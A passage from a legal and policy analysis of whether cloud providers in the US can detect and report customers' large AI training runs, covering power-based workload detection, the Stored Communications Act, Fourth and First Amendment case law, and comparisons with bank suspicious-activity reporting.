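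A more basic weakness is that the readings may not be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own software and not the system underneath. But large AI developers often rent whole machines and install their own operating systems. The customer may then control the program that reports the readings, so the provider would need a separate source that the customer doesn't control.

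One such source is the power cable. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cable supplying a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in power as the chip updated the model's weights.

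They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises it had not been trained on, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during a weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A probe like this needs physical access, which is a serious obstacle for an outside inspector but not for a cloud company that owns the building. A bigger problem is that the method may not work on a full cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip with fairly small models and made sure every recording of training contained a complete weight update. In a very large run, a single update may take longer than five seconds.

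Changes in how developers train models could make both methods less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computation is inference. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs. A provider could instead count all of a customer's compute, but then it would flag any company with a popular chatbot.

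Finer measurements also weaken the legal case for logging. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who recovered a model's weights from chips' physical signals. If a reading is detailed enough to reveal what a chip is processing, a customer could argue that it counts as contents. One power reading per second is very unlikely to raise that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million per second, but their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer, so a provider could collect much less.

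### How a right to inspect could weaken the SCA

If a provider decides that outside measurements are not enough and adds a contract term allowing it to inspect customers' code and data, customers could lose some of their legal protection. This is because the SCA bans a provider from disclosing contents only if it holds them "solely" to store or process them for the customer.

A murder case in San Diego has put that condition in doubt. Adrian Pina, who is accused of killing his brother Samuel, wanted two years of Samuel's posts and messages from Snap and Meta to support a claim of self-defence. The companies replied that the SCA barred them from disclosing contents in response to a defendant's subpoena. In July 2024, the California Court of Appeal ruled that the SCA did not protect the material, because the companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business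 purposes. The trial judge would review the messages privately before Pina's lawyers saw any of them.

Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, object that no other court had read the law this way. They argue that checking files for malware or illegal images is a form of processing, and that a company that hopes to profit from a service is still providing it. Their argument is persuasive for security checks, which customers expect as part of the service, but less so for advertising, which benefits the company more than the user.

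The ACLU of Northern California (2025) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, often disagree, but both filed briefs supporting the companies (for the Chamber's, see *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, 2025). In September 2024, the California Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court will address discoverability of Facebook posts in criminal cases*, 2024). The parties had finished their written arguments by January 2025, according to a law firm's case summary (GMSR, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*), and the case was still pending in July 2026. Until the court decides, other California judges may find the appeal ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. Federal courts do not have to follow a state court's view of a federal law, whatever the California Supreme Court decides.

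If the appeal court's reasoning survived, a provider that rents out chips and has a right to inspect training code for signs of danger would no longer hold that code solely to process it. The SCA would then not stop the provider from voluntarily giving the code, or the finished model's weights, to a government or a rival, though its contract with the customer might. Someone suing the customer could try to subpoena the weights from the provider. The SCA's rules on when the government needs a warrant for contents also use the word "solely", so they might not apply either, and the customer would have to rely on the Constitution and state law.

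The SCA's ban on giving customer records to the government has no such condition. Read literally, the statute would then let a provider send BIS a customer's model weights but not the customer's name. Congress almost certainly didn't intend that, which is a good reason to doubt the ruling.

A cautious provider could limit its inspection rights to usage readings, or to security checks that form part of the service. The riskiest contract term would let it search customers' files on a regulator's behalf, because that access is the hardest to describe as storage or processing for the customer. Confidential computing largely avoids the problem, since a provider that cannot read the files has little reason to ask for permission to search them.

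## Does the US Constitution protect customers' cloud records?

The Constitution probably protects the code, training data and model weights that a customer keeps on a cloud provider's machines, but probably not the provider's records of how many chips the customer rents or the hours it uses them.

Congress could amend the SCA to permit training reports, but it could not waive the Fourth Amendment or the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The Constitution also applies to some arrangements that the SCA may not cover, such as a data centre built for a single tenant. Both amendments restrict only governments, so a provider that reads a customer's files for its own reasons violates neither.

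### From dialled numbers to phone locations

Officials carry out a "search" when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police usually need a warrant to do this, which requires probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. Training a large model is not a crime, so a government will struggle to collect a record routinely if reading it counts as a search.

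The main rule on records held by companies is the third-party doctrine, under which police do not need a warrant for information that a person voluntarily gave to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to phone records in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In 1976, a man robbed a woman in Baltimore and then began phoning her. The phone company, at the request of police who had no warrant, recorded the numbers that a suspect, Michael Smith, dialled from home, and one of them was hers. The Court held that the police did not need a warrant because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the phone company. It had treated bank records the same way three years earlier.

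In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone companies' records of cell tower connections, which investigators had used to trace a robbery suspect's movements. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal far more about a person's life than dialled numbers do, and because people can hardly manage without a phone and so do not really choose to share them.

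The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it around that time. Google began with 19 anonymous users and eventually named three, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, an optional feature that logged a phone's position roughly every two minutes.

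The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on, and that the police had looked at only two hours of his movements. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had still conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

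### Are chip-hours more like phone numbers or locations?

*Chatrie* narrowed the third-party doctrine without abolishing it. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* reduces the new test to whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. Chip-hours look more like dialled phone numbers than location data on both counts. They show how many machines a business rented, not which doctor or church anyone visits, and the provider needs them to bill the customer.

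Lu, whose autumn 2025 article is the fullest treatment of the subject, reached the same conclusion before *Chatrie*. She groups usage logs and purchases of compute with other transactional records, such as IP addresses, in which several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written shortly before *Chatrie*, reports that federal courts have generally refused to apply *Carpenter* even to police databases of number plates. The Supreme Court also wrote in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as people.

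There is also a reasonable case that the Constitution does protect these records. Phone companies kept location records for their own business purposes too, and the government still lost in *Carpenter*. A start-up that wants to train a large model has little choice but to rent chips, and it cannot rent them without generating usage records. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchase history, and an invoice from Amazon's cloud division is more or less a purchase history. Alito thought such records still fell within the third-party doctrine, but he warned that the majority's reasoning had no clear limit.

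That case seems unlikely to succeed for monthly totals. Kagan's main concern was that the government could reconstruct anyone's movements at will, and a count of rented chips gives it no comparable power over people's lives. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be most willing to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities, and chip-hours fit neither description.

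It is less clear whether the Constitution protects detailed measurements. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city-owned utility searched people's homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the pattern revealed what was happening inside. It allowed the practice because the city was collecting the data to run a power grid, not to look for criminals. A cloud customer would probably have a weaker claim, since a data centre is not a home and the provider owns the building. But if a regulator demanded readings detailed enough to show what a chip was processing, the customer could argue that they were no longer just billing data.

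Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, would ask who owns the data. Google's terms called Location History "your information" and let users edit, export or delete it, so he considered it Chatrie's property. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Chatrie the Shrinking Third Party Doctrine* (2026) points out that this approach would make a company's contracts more important. For cloud customers, it would probably produce much the same result as Kagan's approach. The contract usually leaves customers in control of their content, but the provider creates the usage log, which the customer cannot edit or delete.

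A demand for the names of all customers above a certain number of chips resembles what lawyers call a "reverse" request, in which a company searches its records for anyone who matches a description. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that state courts disagree about such requests for people's internet search terms. Colorado's supreme court required a warrant and Pennsylvania's did not. But search terms reveal what people are thinking about, so even the Colorado ruling may not help a customer that objects only to having its chips counted.

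### Code, training data and weights

Lu treats encrypted contents differently from usage figures. She compares encryption to putting papers in a locked container, which courts have long protected even when someone else holds it. A customer that pays for confidential computing has taken deliberate steps to keep everyone out, including the provider.

Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy. He compared encryption to writing a letter in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they obtained it lawfully. His critics replied that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read a well-encrypted file.

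*Chatrie* makes this dispute less important. Kagan listed emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things people reasonably regard as their own, even on Google's servers, without asking whether they were encrypted. Kerr supported the government in that case, but he accepts that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers" (Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*). A customer that stores unencrypted files on rented machines now has a much better claim than Lu's encryption argument alone would give it.

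The claim is not certain, because Kagan listed those materials as a comparison without ruling on them, and she was writing about phone users, not companies with computing clusters. But the Court has applied the Fourth Amendment to corporate papers since 1906. A law that made providers send training data or weights to a regulator without a warrant or other review would probably be unconstitutional.

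Lu thinks the 2024 BIS proposal came close to this problem because it covered models by what they could do, which a provider cannot tell from an invoice. That seems too pessimistic, because in practice the test would probably have been an amount of compute.

### When a provider becomes a government agent

A government cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by having a company do the searching. The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company is acting for the government, so the federal appeals courts have developed their own. Lu describes three versions.

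| Courts | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know about the search and go along with it, and did the company mean to help the government rather than itself? |
| First Circuit | How far did the government start, join or control the search, and whose interests was the company mainly serving? |
| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the company perform a public function, act under government compulsion or cooperate with the government? One is enough. |

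The most useful examples involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's software matched a user's files against digital fingerprints of known images. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no law required it to scan. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business reasons for scanning.

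A cloud company has obvious business reasons to count chip-hours. It would have more trouble explaining why it started reading customers' training code just after Congress passed a law on the subject, especially if it had promised not to. Companies have their own reasons to search for abuse images, which are illegal and damage their reputations, but they usually want to keep customers who train very large models. An order to scan code would probably make the provider a government agent under all three tests.

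Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have done so, because it required providers to report runs they knew about but not to search for them. Lu is probably right, although the proposal's penalties and audits would have given providers some reason to search.

Government encouragement can be enough to bring a private company's search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), some of the federal rules at issue allowed railways to test workers for alcohol and drugs but didn't require it. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. The Fourth Amendment might also apply if a regulator pressed cloud providers to scan customers' files and asked to see what they found, even if it never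 ordered the scans.

Even when a company searches for its own reasons, officials need a warrant to search further than the company did. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when software flags a file that no employee has opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that officials needed a warrant to open such files. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officials to open them without one, partly because a digital fingerprint is so reliable that opening the file merely confirms the match. A classifier that infers training from power readings is much less reliable, and its alarm doesn't reveal what is in the code. Officials would probably need a warrant to read the code in any of these courts.

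### Consent in the terms of service

A customer can agree to a search, but judges disagree about whether accepting a company's standard terms counts. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user consented to Microsoft scanning his online folders when he accepted terms that let it examine and disclose his files to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that email customers kept their expectation of privacy even though the provider's terms let it access their messages.

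A New York judge took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014). She held that using a service does not end a person's expectation of privacy, but that it can amount to consent to a search if the terms clearly warn that the company will help the police. She found that one company's policy met that standard but that another's, which mentioned law enforcement only in passing, did not.

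Lu found nothing in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google saying that they would monitor customers' content for law enforcement, so she doubts that their existing terms would be enough. *Chatrie* supports her, because the majority found a search even though, as Alito pointed out, Google had told users it could share their locations with the police. Kagan stressed that Google did not explain in its prompts how often it would record people's locations, and sometimes warned them that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature.

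A developer whose lawyers spend months on a cloud contract is in a different position from someone setting up a phone. If the contract stated exactly what the provider would send to BIS, the developer could hardly claim surprise. It might still argue, as it could under the SCA, that forced consent is not real consent.

### The provider's own objection

Providers have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. Los Angeles used to require hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, cars and means of payment, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because operators could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

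The hotels won this case by asserting their own rights, so their guests' expectations of privacy did not matter. The same reasoning could help a cloud provider. If records of chip-hours are the provider's business records, the provider has a right to object when the government demands them, even though the customer has little right to do so.

The ruling in *Patel* is narrow. It left the duty to keep records in place and required the city only to offer a review if a hotel objected. The Court added that officers could issue administrative subpoenas on the spot, without probable cause. A standing duty to report is harder to fit into this scheme, and a judge relied on *Patel* to block New York City's requirement for monthly reports on home-sharing.

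The government might instead argue that renting out compute is a "closely regulated" business, which is subject to looser rules on inspections. The Court has recognised only four such industries, which Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists as firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one posed a clear and significant risk to the public. Most cloud computing would fail that test too. The government could make a better argument for the few clusters large enough to train the most capable models, but it would first need to regulate them much more than it does now.

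*Patel* may also be a less secure precedent than it looks. When the Court decided *Chatrie*, only two of the five justices in the *Patel* majority were still serving, compared with three of the four dissenters.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and a compulsory report is a kind of speech. But courts are lenient about commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

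Lu expects mandatory reports of names, payment details and chip-hours to survive a constitutional challenge easily. Providers already have the information, nobody disputes what it means, and courts accept national security as a substantial reason for requiring it. Because the legal test is lenient, a judge would probably defer to the government even if providers objected that a determined customer would evade the rule by splitting up its training run.

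A court might apply a much stricter test if providers had to report whether a model could help hackers, because that calls for an opinion. The provider would have to guess what the model was for and what it could do. The Ninth Circuit applied a stricter test in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law requiring online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. It held that the reports probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies give opinions on a contested subject and pushed them to restrict lawful content. A report on a model's dangers would more clearly require such opinions than push providers to restrict lawful content. A regulator can avoid the issue by asking for the number of operations and drawing its own conclusions.

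### Orders to build decryption tools

If a customer uses confidential computing, a government that wants to see what is being processed would have to make the provider redesign its system. The closest precedent is from 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, partly on free speech grounds. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, which left open whether the government can compel a company to write such software (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

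Lu argues that ordering a cloud company to write code that defeats its own encryption would be unconstitutional. Courts have accepted since the 1990s that computer code can be speech. Cloud companies' encryption is tied to their public promises about privacy, so the order would force them to contradict their own message. A court would then uphold it only if it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lu thinks that weakening every customer's protection to find a few dangerous models would be far too broad, especially as customers could add their own encryption.

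The main objection is that a decryption tool performs a task without expressing a view. Nobody would read its code to learn Amazon's views on privacy, and Amazon could still denounce the law that required the tool. Governments already make companies build things they might not want to. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, for example, requires phone companies to design their networks so that the police can tap them, and no court seems to have struck it down as compelled speech. However, the act doesn't require those companies to decrypt messages when they don't have the key.

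A ruling issued after Lu's article strengthens this objection. Defense Distributed, which publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns, challenged New Jersey's restrictions on sharing them, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of that challenge. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, a summary by the gun-control advocates Everytown Law, explains that anyone who claims protection for code must now show that the particular use is expressive, because the "mere possibility of expressive use" is not enough.

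In April, the Third Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

Cloud companies could still try to meet the Third Circuit's standard by pointing to their promises to customers, but their argument would then depend on what they say about the code rather than on the code itself. Lu's conclusion looks doubtful on free speech grounds, though a government that obtained such a tool would need a warrant or some other lawful basis to use it on a customer's files.

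### Foreign customers have weaker rights

Lu mostly assumes that customers have constitutional rights, but foreigners abroad generally do not. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to American agents' warrantless search of a Mexican man's homes in Mexico, because he was a foreigner with no significant voluntary connection to the United States and the property was abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

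Keeping data in the United States may not protect foreign customers much. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that American agencies needed no warrant to collect the emails of a foreigner living abroad, even though they collected them inside the United States. A foreign company that had rented a large American cluster for years could reasonably argue that it had developed a substantial connection to the country, but few companies would want to rely on that argument.

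The 2024 proposal was aimed at these customers. The presidential order behind its identification rules treated anyone located in the United States, and any company organised under American law, as American, so almost every customer named in a training report would have been abroad. Judging by *Suzlon*, such customers may well have rights under the SCA, but Congress could remove those rights by amending the statute.

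An American cloud company could rely on *Patel* or the First Amendment to challenge a report about a customer in Shanghai just as it could for one in San Francisco, because it would be asserting its own constitutional rights. If Congress rewrote the SCA, the most likely constitutional challenge to reports on foreign customers would therefore come from the companies that had to send them.

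## Why can banks report their customers?

American banks send the Treasury millions of reports on their customers every year, without waiting for a subpoena and often without telling the customer. Congress made this possible by requiring the reports, protecting banks from lawsuits over them, and exempting reports required by other federal laws from the main financial privacy statute. It has not done the same for cloud companies. Egan and Heim modeled their compute scheme on banking, so the banks' record is also evidence of what such a scheme might achieve.

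### Cash reports and the Supreme Court

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 after hearing that Americans were using secret foreign accounts to evade tax and hide the profits of crime, and that some large American banks had stopped copying the cheques they handled. The act let the Treasury make banks keep records, including their customers' identities. Officials could obtain these records only through existing legal process. The act also let the Treasury require reports of some transactions. The main domestic report covered cash deposits, withdrawals and exchanges of more than $10,000.

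A bankers' association, a bank, the American Civil Liberties Union and several depositors challenged the act. A lower court blocked the domestic reports, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld them 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It held that making banks keep records was not a search, because the records stayed with the bank. It also held that the reports did not violate the banks' own rights, because a bank was a party to the transaction, earned money from it and already had much of the information. The Court accepted that banks would have to ask customers for some details solely for the government, but found the demand limited enough to be reasonable.

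Most of this reasoning applies to a cloud company that reports chip-hours. It is a party to the rental and counts the hours for its own billing. But the Court did not decide whether the banks' reports violated customers' rights. None of the depositors had claimed to have made a cash transaction large enough to report, so they had no standing to object.

A customer's objection reached the U.S. Supreme Court two years later in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which is unrelated to the 2020 *Miller* case about Google's scanning. Firefighters in Georgia had found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a warehouse rented to Mitch Miller. Treasury agents subpoenaed his two banks, and prosecutors used copies of his cheques to help prove a conspiracy. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective. The Court held that he could not challenge them, because the records belonged to the banks and depositors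 take the risk that a bank will pass on their information.

*Miller* is the foundation of the third-party doctrine, but it concerned subpoenas for one suspect's bank records. In a footnote, the Court stressed that the government had not made a wide-ranging inquiry into people's personal affairs. Neither case squarely decides whether customers can object to a law that gives banks a standing duty to report them.

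The court victory did not by itself lead banks to file many reports. Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### A privacy law for bank customers

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. According to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the act generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and let them object before a bank discloses their records. Agencies may obtain the records only in the ways listed in the U.S. Code's *Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978* (2010), such as with a subpoena, a warrant or the customer's consent. The SCA, which Congress passed eight years later, has a similar list.

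The 1978 act, however, covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, not corporations. The SCA has no such limit. An AI company therefore has more statutory protection for records of its chip-hours than for its bank statements, even though the bank statements would probably show what it pays for chips.

### How a suspicious activity report works

The cash report is required above a fixed amount, but in 1992 Congress added a report that depends on the bank's judgment. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions, and since 1996 banks have done so on a standard form, the suspicious activity report (SAR).

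Suppose a small furniture importer starts receiving large transfers from companies that have no obvious connection with furniture. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318* and the 1978 privacy act together determine what happens next:

1. **The bank must report.** The Treasury may require a report of any suspicious transaction "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". Its rules for banks generally apply from $5,000 and allow 30 days to file. The bank does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime.
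2. **The importer cannot successfully sue over the report.** The bank is immune from private claims under federal law, state law and any contract, including a promise of confidentiality. The immunity does not prevent a government from taking action against the bank.
3. **The bank must keep the report secret.** Neither the bank nor government officials may tell the importer about it. Banks can still discuss the underlying problem. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may talk to customers about possible fraud without revealing a report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.
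4. **The financial privacy act gives way.** Even if the customer were an individual whom the act protects, the bank could not use it as a reason to withhold the report.

The fourth step depends on section 3413(d) of the privacy act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 3413*, nothing in the act authorises a bank to withhold information that it must report under "any Federal statute or rule promulgated thereunder". The clause also covers reports unrelated to money laundering and reports required by laws passed after 1978. Congress can therefore give an agency the power to require a new report from banks without amending the privacy act.

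Banks can also volunteer information. Wolters Kluwer's *Exceptions to the RFPA*, a guide for compliance staff, explains that a bank may tell the government that it has information relevant to a possible violation of a statute or regulation.

Courts have already tested the immunity against ECPA, the same law that protects cloud customers. In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank* (1997), a customer sued under both ECPA and the financial privacy act because his bank had let federal agents see his electronic transfers. The Eleventh Circuit let part of the case proceed because the bank had apparently acted on the agents' spoken instructions rather than its own suspicion. It read the immunity as requiring a good-faith suspicion, while the First and Second Circuits have held that it doesn't require good faith. On either view, Congress has given a bank that files an ordinary SAR a defence to an ECPA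 claim.

Identity checks came last, when section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying new customers. Under the resulting rules, a bank collects a name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth, then verifies enough of this to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. BIS borrowed much of this approach for its 2024 cloud proposal.

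### The clause missing from the SCA

Unlike section 3413(d), none of the SCA's exceptions covers a duty to report under another federal law. If one did, the 2024 training reports would probably have complied with the SCA, as long as IEEPA gave BIS the power to require them.

The privacy act also mentions IEEPA by name. Agencies that use IEEPA to control foreign accounts can request the names, addresses, account numbers and account types of customers associated with a foreign country, without giving those customers the usual notice. The agencies still need a subpoena or another permitted method.

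This history supports Salgado and Litt's argument that IEEPA does not override the SCA. In 1978, Congress made the financial privacy law yield to reporting rules and provided for IEEPA, but it did neither when it passed the SCA in 1986. The government could reply that the comparison proves little, because banks were already filing reports in 1978 and Congress had a system to protect, whereas nobody was asking computer companies to report their customers in 1986.

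That reply is less convincing for 2001. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the PATRIOT Act, which introduced the banks' identity checks, also rewrote the SCA's rules on voluntary disclosure. Congress considered both systems in the same law, after a terrorist attack, and gave cloud companies an emergency exception but no general exception for required reports.

The Treasury could not easily solve the problem by treating cloud companies as banks. The U.S. Code (2020) lets it extend the Bank Secrecy Act to businesses that do similar work to financial institutions, or whose cash transactions are useful to investigators, but renting out processors fits neither description.

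### Banks and compute providers compared

| | Banks | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Must identify and verify customers, and usually the owners of corporate customers | No general duty; export rules require ownership checks for some data centres |
| Monitoring | Must watch for suspicious transactions | No general duty; providers log use for billing, maintenance and detecting abuse |
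| Reporting | Must report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious transactions | No duty to report customers' training runs; the SCA probably forbids routine reports to US agencies without consent |
| Immunity | Broad immunity from private claims, including breach of contract | Good-faith defences under the SCA and IEEPA, but no immunity written for training reports |
| Secrecy | Must not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report | May usually tell the customer about a government demand, unless a court orders otherwise |
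| Sharing between firms | Registered firms may share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, with legal protection | The SCA permits sharing records with private firms, but contracts and antitrust law may limit it |

A compute scheme may not need the secrecy that applies to some bank reports. Secrecy makes sense when a warning would let a customer move stolen money, but much less when a developer already knows that any run above 10^26 operations triggers a report. Cash reports have no comparable secrecy rule, and in *Shultz* the Court noted that banks were free to tell customers about them.

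### How much use the reports get

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. These figures come from *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Officials at hundreds of agencies can look up names in FinCEN's database, and they ran more than 63.9 million searches that year.

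It is harder to say how many of the reports help anyone. FinCEN's most informative figures come from the IRS's criminal investigators. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing. Those filings may not all have helped, since anyone who regularly deposits large amounts of cash will appear in the database. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, so investigators seem to use the reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect.

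The FBI's figures allow a rough calculation. Across five of its crime programmes, it counted 20,132 SARs involving people under investigation:

20,132 ÷ 4,800,000 = about 0.4%

This understates the share of useful reports, because other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, used a different measure in a 2018 survey. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That measure also misses reports that officials read without needing to call the bank.

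FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database, and 91% said the information was valuable. But only about 1,400 users responded, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. Congress seems to have wanted better evidence. In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, it required the Justice Department to report how often the filings contain information that leads to further action.

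The small share of cases that begin with a bank report is the more relevant measure for monitoring AI training. Bank reports are more useful when police are already investigating thousands of suspects and can search the reports for their names. No agency has a comparable list of people suspected of dangerous AI training, so an agency would have to find its leads in the training reports themselves.

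### Why banks file so many

Banks have good reason to report when in doubt, because they are immune from liability if they report an innocent customer but may face large penalties if they fail to report a guilty one. FinCEN's civil penalties exceeded $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all of it from TD Bank. In October 2026, another regulator fined American Express National Bank $350 million for failings that included not reporting about $13 billion in suspicious activity, according to a notice republished by Newsroom America.

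Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers much more than writing reports. A compute scheme would cost far less in total because it would involve few companies and customers, and the largest providers already have compliance departments. The cost could still matter to a small company that rents out chips. Large firms do much of the reporting in banking, where the ten most frequent filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

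Reporting can also harm customers. A bank that has reported a customer several times may decide that the account is no longer worth the risk and close it. In 2023, the *New York Times* described people and small businesses whose banks had closed their accounts with little explanation. The secrecy rule prevents banks from saying whether they filed a report, so customers cannot correct errors in one. This is also partly why nobody has published a reliable count of mistaken closures. Closing an account can harm an investigation too, so Congress has protected banks that keep an account open at the request of law enforcement.

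Cloud companies would probably be too lenient with their largest customers. A bank loses little when it drops a small restaurant, but a cloud company that drops a leading AI developer may lose billions of dollars, so it would be tempted to overlook warning signs. An unknown start-up is more likely to be dropped, like the restaurant. If it lost access to its chips halfway through a training run, it might not find enough elsewhere to finish.

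### Washington is cutting back the bank rules

The bank reporting system that compute proposals copied in 2023 is changing. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks put more effort into high-risk customers and less into what it called "check-the-box" work. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its compliance programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failings in how the bank ran it. Federal banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before some of those actions. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July without that requirement, according to a guide by the accounting firm BDO (2026).

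The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* on a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Either could happen, because a bank that spends less time on harmless customers may look harder at suspicious ones, or it may just spend less on monitoring overall.

FinCEN has also reduced its demands for some kinds of information. In November 2026, it withdrew a plan to collect details on much smaller cross-border transfers, as reported in Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. On 19 November, it proposed to stop requiring banks to recheck a company's owners each time the company opens another account, according to Gayed (2026), *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*.

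The most important change for compute concerns shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help providers find out who was behind a customer. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted all companies formed in the United States from that register and said it would delete the information it held about Americans. Banks must still ask their corporate customers who owns them. A cloud company could ask too, but it would have no complete federal register to check the answer against.

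### Splitting cash and splitting training runs

A customer who wants to deposit $18,000 in cash without the bank reporting it might deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is called structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986, not in 2001 as Egan and Heim write.

Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that banks must count a customer's cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day, even at different branches or in different accounts. A customer can avoid this rule by splitting the cash between two days or two banks, although either pattern may lead to a SAR.

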